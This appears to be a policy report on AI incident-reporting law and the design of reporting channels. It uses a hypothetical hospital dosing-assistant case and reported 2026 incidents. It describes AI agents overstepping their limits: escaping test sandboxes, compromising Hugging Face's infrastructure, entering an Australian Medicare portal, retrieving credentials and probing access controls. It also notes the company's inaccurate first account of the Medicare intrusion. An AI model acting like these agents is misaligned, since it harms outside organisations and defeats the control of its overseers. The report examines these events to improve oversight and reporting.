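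The EU rules have a different weakness, in that neither Article 73 nor the Code sets a shorter deadline for a continuing danger. A developer has the same 10 days to report whether the faulty system has been switched off or is still proposing doses. At the earlier example's hypothetical rate of one death every two days, five more patients would die in that time. A law meant to protect people who are still exposed would do better to combine California's 24-hour deadline with the EU's broader list of harms.

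### How an incomplete first report works

Developers may not be able to explain an AI failure within two days, so these deadlines are realistic only if the first report can have gaps. Article 73 lets a developer send an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one. In its draft guidance, the European Commission says developers *should* do this if they need to in order to report on time. For example, a developer may not know after two days whether a power cut has done irreversible damage, which is part of the definition of a serious incident. The Commission wants the developer to report anyway and settle the question afterwards.

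The Code of Practice is more specific about what the first report can leave out. That report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, what the developer is doing in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. Dates can be approximate, and the developer notes any information it doesn't have yet. The root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come in a later report.

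On day 4, the developer of the dosing assistant could already fill in most of the report. It knows that the assistant proposed at least four wrong doses at one hospital, starting on the evening of day 1, and that the hospital has switched the assistant off for blood thinners. The developer could recommend that the authorities ask other hospitals to check their orders. It doesn't know the cause or how many hospitals have the same problem. The report would fit on one page and give a regulator enough to act on.

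A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Reporting early also makes repairs easier under Article 73. Until it has told the authority, the developer may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The Commission's draft treats software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as possible alterations. An engineer who tests a patch on the live system before anyone has told the authority could therefore break the law. It would make no sense to delay a repair for this reason, and a brief first report, with a saved copy of the faulty version, should avoid the problem.

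Staged reports cause some confusion for their recipients. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission's template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official could mistake a developer's first guess for its conclusion.

### When a developer becomes "aware"

When the reporting period starts is easier to dispute than how long it lasts. Suppose there were no exception for medical devices, so that Article 73 applied. A patient who received a doubled dose dies on day 3, and the hospital mentions the death when it calls the developer on day 4. On day 9, the hospital's doctors conclude that the dose caused the death.

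The developer could argue that on day 4 it was aware of a fault and a death, but not of a serious incident, because an incident is serious only if it "leads to" the harm. It would then have become aware on day 9, and its report would be due on day 19 instead of day 14.

The 10-day limit for reporting a death starts when the developer is aware of the incident, and it makes more sense for that to mean knowing about the death and having some reason to connect it with the system than having proof of a link. Article 73 already requires an immediate report as soon as the developer suspects a link, so a limit that started only at proof would start after that duty had arisen and would hardly ever matter. But the Commission's draft doesn't define awareness, so a company that wants more time could still argue, though weakly, that it means proof.

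It is also unclear whose awareness counts. Article 73 refers to the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer", and in the example the hospital knew a day before the developer. Under the draft, the operator takes over the developer's duties if it can't reach the developer, which may be what "where applicable" means. Inside a company, a support agent might read a complaint on Monday that the safety team doesn't see until Friday. The US consumer product rule allows five working days for this kind of delay, but Article 73 and SB 53's reporting provision have no similar allowance, so a lawyer could defend either Monday or Friday as the date the company became aware.

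The Code of Practice gives developers another reason to start counting the reporting deadline late, since they must first be aware that their own model was involved. A company might know about a cyberattack for weeks before it traces the attack to its agents. This delay is limited because a reasonably likely suspicion is enough to require a report. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so they would find it difficult to claim they were unaware of an incident that had been in the news.

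SB 53 counts from "discovering" the incident, which raises the same problem. In each case, the company initially decides what it knew and when, so it can get a later deadline by investigating slowly. Legislators could reduce this advantage by counting from when the company first receives credible information, as the US consumer product rule tries to do.

### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was alarming by most standards, and a reporting law for advanced AI should cover it.

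Fischer and Presta explain why the EU definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. The attack didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe a fundamental right or seriously harm property. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding and the Act's list doesn't mention such breaches.

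The Code of Practice requires companies to report such attacks within five days. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had probably committed itself to reporting the attack even if the law didn't require it. The AI Office can fine a company for breaching the Act, but would find it harder to fine one for breaching a voluntary commitment.

Some lawyers also object that the Act's research exemption covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act excludes testing before a model is on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and the agents were operating on a real company's computers. OpenAI could reply that it had designed an isolated test and that the escape was an accident. The Act's wording allows that argument, though it would be strange if a developer owed less to an outside victim because it had failed to contain its test.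 Signatories of the Code, at least, agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

California's definition does not fit the incident any better. No one was injured, which rules out the two kinds of critical safety incident that require death or bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but only if the harm reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

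The remaining ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI said the agents had bypassed internal controls, which isn't always the same as deceiving the developer. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because a cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But the agents' behaviour would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the Californian standard so far.

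The attack was one of several such incidents. Anthropic has reported that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests. Across ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

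A series of related incidents can be more worrying than any one of them, even when each is too small to report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a mechanism for adding up such incidents. Neither law requires companies to report near misses or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

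### The AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, whether or not the law required it. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October and said they dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

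Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened a formal one by 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still assessing the companies' answers. Formal proceedings could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

So far, the Commission has not found that either company broke the law or that OpenAI was required to report. It can ask questions without deciding either point. A formal case about incident reporting would probably force it to decide whether a cyberattack by an AI agent is a serious incident when nobody gets hurt, and the companies could challenge that decision in court. Until then, a developer in the same situation has a voluntary five-day deadline, but it is unclear whether the law requires a report.

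The public complaint about OpenAI's report is that it was incomplete, but the system invites incomplete first reports. The complaint is consistent with that system if the AI Office accepts gaps at first and objects only when a company hasn't filled them some months later. But a developer that fears criticism for an early, thin report may wait until it can send a thorough one.

### Proposals for wider duties

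OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Broadening the definition of a reportable incident would help most, since a shorter deadline would make no difference to an event like the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could add serious cyberattacks by a developer's own agents, as the Code of Practice does, even when no one is injured.

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour. Merken and Scarcella described two proposals in September. One bill would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, so it would cover some events before they cause harm. The other proposal would give companies a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they were doing so. It might prevent some incidents, but it wouldn't require companies to report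 them.

Companies may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would still violate California law.

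Fischer and Presta report that, in the meantime, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord, a political promise that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. Australia's government is planning its own law.

### The rest of the world

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they depend on what foreign companies or their own hospitals and banks tell them. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft legislation up to 30 July 2026, and noted each kind of rule they could confirm a jurisdiction lacked.

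On serious incident reporting, the researchers found 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences. Only three provisions state both a reporting deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The figures count provisions, so one jurisdiction can contribute several to either total, and they exclude the United States and China. The number of working reporting duties is probably much closer to three than to 27, because a duty is hard to enforce without a deadline and easy to ignore without a consequence.

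Most existing reporting duties come from older regulations and apply to the organizations those regulations already covered, such as online platforms and supervised firms. The company that trained the model usually has no duty to report. In the dosing example, reporting would therefore fall to the hospital, which can see the harm but can't tell whether the fault lies in the product or the underlying model.

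Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of provisions across all the areas they studied were in binding law. Some countries may go further. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers.

### Who has to tell end users or the public

Incident laws in the EU and California require developers to report to an authority. They don't require developers to notify end users at the same time or to warn the public. The duties in New York and Illinois also center on a report to the state.

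California's SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. A hospital couldn't use this summary to find out whether its own software was dangerous, and the summary could come a year after the incident.

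In the EU, a report can lead to a warning only after an official decides that it should. The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving a report under Article 73 to take appropriate measures, and it can require a company to alert end users under EU product law. If the dosing assistant's developer learned of a death on day 4, and the developer and the authority each used all the time allowed, the report would arrive on day 14 and the authority would act on day 21. In the original timeline, the developer warned the other hospitals on day 5 without waiting for an order.

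A separate part of the AI Act comes closer to requiring notice. A developer that has reason to think a high-risk system doesn't meet the Act's requirements must correct the problem and inform the operators. This duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. It depends on a breach of the Act's technical requirements, so a developer still looking for the cause of an incident might say it doesn't yet know of a breach.

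Some laws that aren't specific to AI require companies to tell the public or the people affected, but their purpose is to protect investors or personal data. Merken and Scarcella point out that US securities rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident is material to investors. That disclosure is public, but an incident can endanger patients without being material to investors. All 50 US states also require companies to notify individuals when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and EU data protection law has a similar rule for high-risk breaches. If hackers stole patients' records from the dosing assistant, those patients would probably be notified, but the AI-specific laws don't require anyone to notify a patient who received twice the right dose.

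## How reports travel between end users, operators, developers and authorities

In the dosing example, the nurse asks her question on day 2 and the developer notifies the other hospitals on day 5. During those three days, her observation goes through a pharmacist, a hospital manager, a support agent and an engineer, any of whom could stop it by mistake.

| Step | What arrives | Who decides | What goes out | How the report disappears |
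|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse to pharmacy, day 2 | One dose that looks too high | The pharmacist on duty | A corrected order | The pharmacist takes it for a typing mistake and records nothing |
| Pharmacy to hospital management, day 3 | Four orders with the same error | The manager responsible for patient safety | An instruction to stop using the assistant for blood thinners | The hospital files four separate medication errors and nobody connects them to the software |
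| Hospital to developer, day 4 | The orders, the patients' weights and the software version | A support agent, then the safety team | A request for logs | The agent tells the hospital to check its data entry and closes the ticket |
| Developer to authority | A short first report | An official at the regulator | Questions to the developer, perhaps an order to warn customers | It goes to the wrong agency, or to one that can't act on it |
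| Developer to other hospitals, day 5 | A notice about doubled doses | Each hospital's head pharmacist | A check of current orders | The developer writes to whoever signed the contract, and that person has left |

The nurse's first call is probably the report most likely to go unrecorded. Correcting the order protects the patient but removes the only sign that something was wrong, and a busy pharmacist has little reason to write down a mistake she has just fixed. The ordering software could log every proposal that staff override, with the proposed and corrected figures, so that the hospital would have a count of overrides even if nobody filed a report.

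At the developer, the complaint joins a queue with complaints about forgotten passwords and slow screens. A single call about a wrong weight looks like user error, but when a second hospital calls about the same problem, it looks like a fault. The developer will notice the connection only if somebody recorded the first call in terms that make the two easy to compare.

The authority matters most if the developer fails to send that notice or doesn't know who its customers are. If the fault is in the product's underlying language model, the report also has to reach the company that trained the model, because other products may have the same problem.

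### The operator's duty to tell the developer

The EU AI Act makes part of this route compulsory for high-risk systems. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). An operator that can't reach the developer takes over the developer's reporting obligations. Under the draft, a developer is considered unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours.

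Suppose again that the AI Act had no exception for medical devices, and that a patient died on day 3 from a dose that the hospital linked to the assistant at noon that day. The hospital has until noon on day 4 to tell the developer. If it calls at noon on day 4 and gets no answer by noon on day 5, it must report to the authority in the developer's place. It also takes over the duty to investigate, and under the draft it should answer an authority's questions within 24 hours.

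The hospital is badly placed to do all this because it can't inspect the software, and its report will be full of gaps. The rule is still valuable because the regulator learns of a death even if the developer has gone bankrupt or doesn't respond.

The operator has to inform the authorities even when the developer responds. This gives the regulator a second account of the incident, from the organisation that saw the harm. The regulator may mistake the two accounts for separate incidents unless they share a reference number.

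The final guidance should require a reply from a person before the hospital counts as having reached the developer. Otherwise, a developer could argue that an automatic email with a ticket number is enough, which would defeat the purpose of the rule because nobody at the company would have read the report.

The duty also starts only with a serious incident. In the original timeline nobody had been hurt by day 3, so this rule would not have required the hospital to call the developer on day 4. The rule doesn't require hospitals to tell each other either. A hospital could cover both gaps in its contract with the developer. It would agree to report near misses, and in return the developer would provide a phone number that someone always answers and promise to pass warnings on. The hospital has time to negotiate, because the operator's duty is part of the high-risk rules that start in December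 2027 at the earliest.

### Channels for users and outsiders

The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories that train the largest models to give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. A downstream developer is a company that builds on somebody else's model, as the maker of the dosing assistant may do.

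Third parties may not know which company to contact. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A reporting form on OpenAI's website would not have helped a victim that didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A shared contact point could have helped if it had passed the evidence to every large developer and each had been required to check its own logs.

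Sidhu and colleagues looked for reporting channels in the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. They found explicit descriptions in the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and no mention in those of Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta or xAI. The survey may understate how many channels exist, because a company can have one that its framework leaves out. But Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for users or the public to report harm, and that existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred. China has required generative AI services to provide a channel for users' reports since 2023.

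Someone also has to read the reports. An email to the agency Services Australia about an OpenAI agent went unread. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has escalation thresholds and staff on call across several departments. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it has a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. These are the companies' own survey answers, and neither company explained in them whether a complaint from an ordinary user could reach the person on duty.

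### California's portal

California's SB 53 required the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a mechanism for both frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. By May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to a secure portal where either could do so confidentially.

There seems to be no public figure for how many reports the portal has received. The first annual report on the incidents Cal OES has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, and the official listing, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no annual report filed yet. The number of qualifying reports may well be tiny. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold.

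The portal would do little to help the nurse. The text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires the same four things in a report from a member of the public as in one from a developer, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company's lawyers can answer that, but a nurse would have to study the statute and would then probably conclude that a doubled dose doesn't qualify. It would be better to ask her what happened and have an official classify the event.

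California still has to decide how officials will sort incident reports by urgency and who will handle them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design choices that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. The question became more pressing in November, when the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts that power, the state will need staff who can recognise an emergency from reports in the portal, including at night.

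### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim, whose work for the research organisation RAND has already come up several times, offer the most systematic guide to these choices. They describe any reporting system along seven dimensions:

- its policy goal
- who sends and who receives reports
- the type of incident, which can concern safety, security or rights
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm
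- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

They then use the framework to compare American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

The comparison suggests that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. A regulator that wants to learn from mistakes needs people to admit them, and people will admit fewer if they expect a fine. To separate the two, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate them. Reports go into the system without the reporter's identity, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

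The railway industry copied this arrangement with much less success. NASA runs the railway scheme too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were apparently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary scheme as readily as airlines did, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

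Pesticides may be a closer parallel to AI than aircraft. Pesticide harm can appear in a field, a kitchen or an emergency room, so farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and several government agencies all report and share data. General-purpose AI is similarly dispersed, and Wei and Heim recommend several reporting channels for different groups.

Wei and Heim's framework is designed for learning and accountability, so speed isn't one of its seven dimensions, though they do suggest a quick initial report for severe incidents, with details later. An urgent channel therefore needs some features that a good learning system can do without, most importantly someone on duty at all hours to receive reports.

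### Choices in designing a channel

A button inside the product is the quickest way for the nurse to report a problem. It can attach the time, the software version and the proposed dose, so she doesn't have to copy them out. But it depends on the developer to build it and, usually, to read the reports. Patients can't use it because they never see the screen, and it disappears when the hospital switches the product off. An external portal covers those cases, but people have to find it and know which product was involved. The dosing assistant should have both. Its button should alert the hospital's pharmacy and the developer at the same time, and the developer's copy should leave out the patient's name.

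Anonymity encourages people to report when they fear retaliation or damage to their reputation. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. But a fully anonymous report is hard to use in an emergency. If someone writes only that an assistant doubled a dose, nobody can ask which hospital it was or whether the patient is all right. Confidential reporting, where only the duty staff can see the person's name and number, is usually the better default. People who still refuse to give a name could get a code that lets them return and answer questions. Staff who report their own employer also need legal protection, which a reporting form can't provide.

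Existing templates differ in their use of free text and fixed fields. The European Commission's draft has open questions, such as "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves firm conclusions about the cause to the final report. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria and offers categories for the cause, including overreliance and human error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions can produce uninformative reports if nobody investigates further. Fixed categories are easier to count and compare, but the nurse would have to diagnose the cause to choose one. She doesn't know whether the fault is in the data, the model or the hospital's installation, and a wrong guess could send the report to the wrong team. One free-text box and a few fixed questions about what she saw would be enough for the first hour.

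In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements without coordinating. Some are duplicates, and the data is hard to combine. A single recipient would solve that, but it might lack the power or expertise to act. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports lose most of their value if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. They also note that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. It seems best to let people report wherever they would naturally turn, and to require the recipients to forward the report under one reference number. The Commission's template supports this in a small way by including a field for other reports about the same event.

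Software can sort far more reports than people can, and can detect when five hospitals have mentioned the same drug. It can also make mistakes that resemble the original fault. A language model that processes the nurse's report may not flag a weight of 154 kilograms, because some patients do weigh that much. A sensible rule is to let software raise a report's priority but never lower it when the reporter has said that a life may be at risk. People will then have to read many false alarms, and tired readers miss things. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same concern about automated monitoring, where many alerts already burden the staff who check them.

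The last choice is how much to tell the reporter. An immediate acknowledgement should give a reference number and a time, and say whether a person has read the report. Later, the developer should tell the reporter what it found. This takes staff time, and company lawyers may dislike it. Leaving the reporter uninformed is probably worse, since a nurse who never hears back has little reason to report the next odd dose. The aviation reporting system regularly publishes feedback on hazards, while some railway companies left their reporting system because they saw no effect.

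Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records for fear that opponents will use them in court. If the nurse and the hospital have their own copies of the dated receipt, the developer can't easily claim later that it first heard of the problem the following week.

### A first report that a nurse can complete

Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report identify the system, how people were using it, the type of harm, its approximate extent and the suspected causes. Reporters would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. That is reasonable for a company, but a member of the public need not give as much detail, so the form below leaves out the cause and the extent of the harm, which the developer can add.

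| Question | The nurse's answer on day 2 |
|---|---|
| What happened, or nearly happened? | The assistant proposed about twice the blood thinner I would expect. I didn't give it. |
| Which product was it, and where? | (The button fills in the product, version and hospital.) |
| When? (Exact, estimated or don't know) | About 2 a.m. today, estimated |
| Has anyone been hurt? (Yes, no or don't know) | Don't know |
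| Could someone die or be seriously hurt if this happens again? (Yes, not sure or no) | Yes |
| Is the system still in use? (Yes, no or don't know) | Yes |
| How can we reach you in the next hour? (Optional) | The ward's telephone number |

She could finish the form in two minutes. A patient's daughter could fill in the same form on an external website, entering the hospital's name and "don't know" for the product.

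If the reporter answers "yes" or "not sure" to the fifth question, the system alerts a person on duty, at any hour. If the answer is "no", the report goes to the ordinary queue. The question is about the next occurrence, so it works for a near miss. It avoids legal terms because the reporter is only helping to set the priority, not deciding whether the event is a serious incident. The form should tell anyone facing an emergency to call for medical help before filing the report.

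The person on duty calls the ward and asks to see another order or two. If the error appears again, that person needs the authority to wake an engineer, advise the hospital to stop using the function, and start preparing a notice to the other hospitals. If nobody responds to the alert within 15 minutes, it should go to a second person. The developer would then have heard about the doubled dose on day 2, two days before the hospital called in the original timeline, though with weaker evidence.

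### Whether trivial reports would drown the serious ones

One objection to an open channel is that it will fill up with complaints about rude chatbots and wrong football scores. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can flood a system with reports, and that reports about flaws may be mostly product complaints.

Judging by older reporting systems, a large volume of reports is probably manageable. The aviation system received two million reports between 1975 and 2023, roughly 42,000 a year or about 115 a day, and it still produces useful warnings. But pilots and air traffic controllers know which details matter, so reports to a public AI channel would each contain more noise.

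Wei and Heim cite a 2015 analysis which estimated that medical device manufacturers, which have a legal duty to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. This suggests that a system can accept reports from patients and doctors without their overwhelming it. The low share from patients and doctors could also mean that few of them know they can report, or that they complain to the manufacturer, which then files the report.

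The severity question should keep the urgent part of the work small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dosing assistant's button produces 2,000 reports a week, of which four describe a real danger to life. Of the people who send those four, 90% answer "yes" or "not sure" to the fifth question. So do 3% of everyone else. The number that reaches the duty desk each week is

4 × 0.9 + 1,996 × 0.03 ≈ 63.

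That is nine reports a day, which take an hour and a half to read at ten minutes each. Reading all 2,000 as carefully would take eight people working full time. The question will miss one dangerous report every two or three weeks, so somebody still has to read the ordinary queue within a day or two.

If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users filed a report each week, OpenAI would receive 80,000 reports a week. With the same proportions as for the smaller product, about 360 a day would reach the duty desk, enough work for about 11 full-time staff. If users learned that "yes" gets a faster answer and 30% of them chose it, OpenAI would need about 100 staff. A company of its size could afford this serious cost, and it could manage with fewer staff by asking people who choose "yes" to say who might be hurt and how.

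A small public agency can't hire 100 people to read complaints. It would do better to let companies take the first reports about their own products and require them to send it a copy immediately of any that mention danger to life. People who don't trust the company, or don't know which one is responsible, could still write to the agency directly.

So far, too few reports has been a bigger problem than too many. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The aviation system receives about that many reports in a day, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the database counts incidents selected by editors rather than raw submissions. Few governments are collecting more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than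 30%, or seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

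## Where the time went when an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that missed OpenAI's email, runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The messages and OpenAI's own account show fairly precisely who caused delays and when.

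An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for figures on health spending, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Who could have shortened it |
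|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI, and perhaps Services Australia |
| OpenAI investigates before telling Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| The email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | OpenAI, which chose the address, and Services Australia, which checked it once a day |
| Staff check that the flaw is real | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
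| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia and the government's cyber agencies |
| The government prepares its announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government |

OpenAI may have found the intrusion slightly before 12 August, the date in the table, because its security team had already documented it by then. The public learned of the intrusion 43 days after that date. OpenAI accounted for 29 of those days and the Australian government for 14.

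### Fifty-four days before anyone noticed

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took actions OpenAI had not authorised. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

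Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other organisations its models had affected. If that search began around 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, then 32 days passed before anyone was looking, and the search took up to 22 more. Without the July attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare intrusion much later or not at all.

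Services Australia didn't notice the breach either, although its security operations centre runs 24 hours a day. Albanese said an inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had missed it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and its models now see stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and "paged our team for urgent human review", as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. If that is right, better monitoring would have saved more time than any reporting deadline could.

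### Four weeks of investigation

OpenAI waited another 29 days because it wanted to give the government a full account. The company later wrote, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner", and added that it should have kept the agencies up to date as it learned more.

Services Australia didn't need a full account to start protecting its website, though OpenAI's wish for one is understandable when it is sorting through billions of test runs, many of which must look odd without being harmful. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so it had presumably been open throughout the investigation, and anyone else who found it could have used it. On 13 August OpenAI could have sent a short notice saying that one of its agents had entered the portal in June, that it did not yet know everything the agent had taken, and that the agency should check the server now.

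OpenAI's review also found activity at three other agencies, which waited different lengths of time to be told. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, about five weeks after finding the activity, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Medicare case became public.

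OpenAI attributed the last delay to its threshold for disclosure, which it said the activity at the institute did not meet because the access seemed consistent with what any member of the public could do. But OpenAI also says that its agents tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The institute could have used a report of this near miss to look for weaknesses. According to Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had just tried and failed to reach non-public data at the institute. A threshold based on what an agent obtained will exclude such attempts, even when the same agent succeeds elsewhere within hours.

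### What OpenAI wrote in its first email

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address where the public can send tips about security problems. The email had five paragraphs and ended with "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

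The email had some merits as a first notice. OpenAI identified the affected page, explained the flaw and listed several things the model had done, such as reading internal files and creating a small test file on the server. The company also offered to brief the agency's security staff and send them evidence.

OpenAI was less helpful about how serious the matter was. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability", a term that also covers a weakness nobody has ever used. It also told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (passwords and similar keys). In its public statement less than three weeks later, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials.

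That correction matters because an agency that thinks someone has taken its passwords should change them immediately. OpenAI may have discovered the credentials only after 10 September. Either way, four weeks of investigation hadn't produced an accurate account of what the model took, and accuracy was supposed to be the main benefit to the agency of waiting. An August notice that left open whether the model had taken credentials would have been earlier and safer to act on.

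The choice of address caused a 35.5-hour delay, since Services Australia's staff opened the email during their "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. It probably slowed the response further, because staff who receive a tip through a public inbox have to check that it is genuine before they alarm anyone, whereas a call from a senior OpenAI employee to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and intelligence agency, would have been hard to treat as routine.

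OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, who was then acting prime minister. Marles says Altman did not mention the incident, though Altman may not have known about it.

### Two weeks inside the government

After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, Services Australia's security team began to test whether the flaw was real, and its chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Staff were already working on repairs and stronger defences that day, before the team had confirmed the flaw. The team confirmed it on Tuesday, and the agency told the Signals Directorate the same day.

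The news then took four more days to reach the prime minister's office. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who is supposed to bring agencies together in a cyber incident, also learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute.

According to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government has well-tested procedures for malicious hackers, but they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in any important way, so they did not consider its wider implications early. On this account, the technical staff treated the incident as a website flaw, and others had to recognise that a company had lost control of an AI agent inside a government system.

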